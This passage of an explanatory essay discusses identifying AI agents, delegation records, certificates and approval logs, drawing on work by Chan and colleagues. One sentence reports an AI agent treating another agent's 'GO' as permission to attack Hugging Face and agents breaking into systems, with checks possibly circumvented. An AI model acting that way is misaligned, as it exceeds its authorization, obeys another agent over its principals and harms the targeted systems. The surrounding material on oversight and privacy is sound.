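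The fraudulent payment would pass every check, because the agent did have authority to return the deposit. Delegation records are better at catching actions that nobody authorized. When one OpenAI agent wrote "GO" and another took this as permission to attack Hugging Face, a system that required signed authorization could have rejected it. But those agents were also breaking into systems, and the check would not have stopped them if they had found a way around it.

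Certificates can also include claims about an agent, for example that a person regularly reviews its actions. They are only as reliable as the organization that issues them. Chan and colleagues cite TrustARC, which certified websites' privacy policies but often failed to check them. One study found that sites with its certificate were less trustworthy than sites without it.

Identifiers also create risks for users. A log of everything an agent does can reveal much of what its user does, and attackers could use an identifier to find valuable targets. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend collecting more information only where an agent's work is riskier, and limiting who can see it. Someone who runs an agent on their own computer may avoid identification altogether. Companies that rent out computing power could notice very large operations of this kind, but probably not a single agent on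 a laptop.

Records of approval need care because they can strengthen the case against a person who had little control. A log entry with an employee's approval of a payment at 4:52 p.m. proves only that someone using the employee's account clicked a button.
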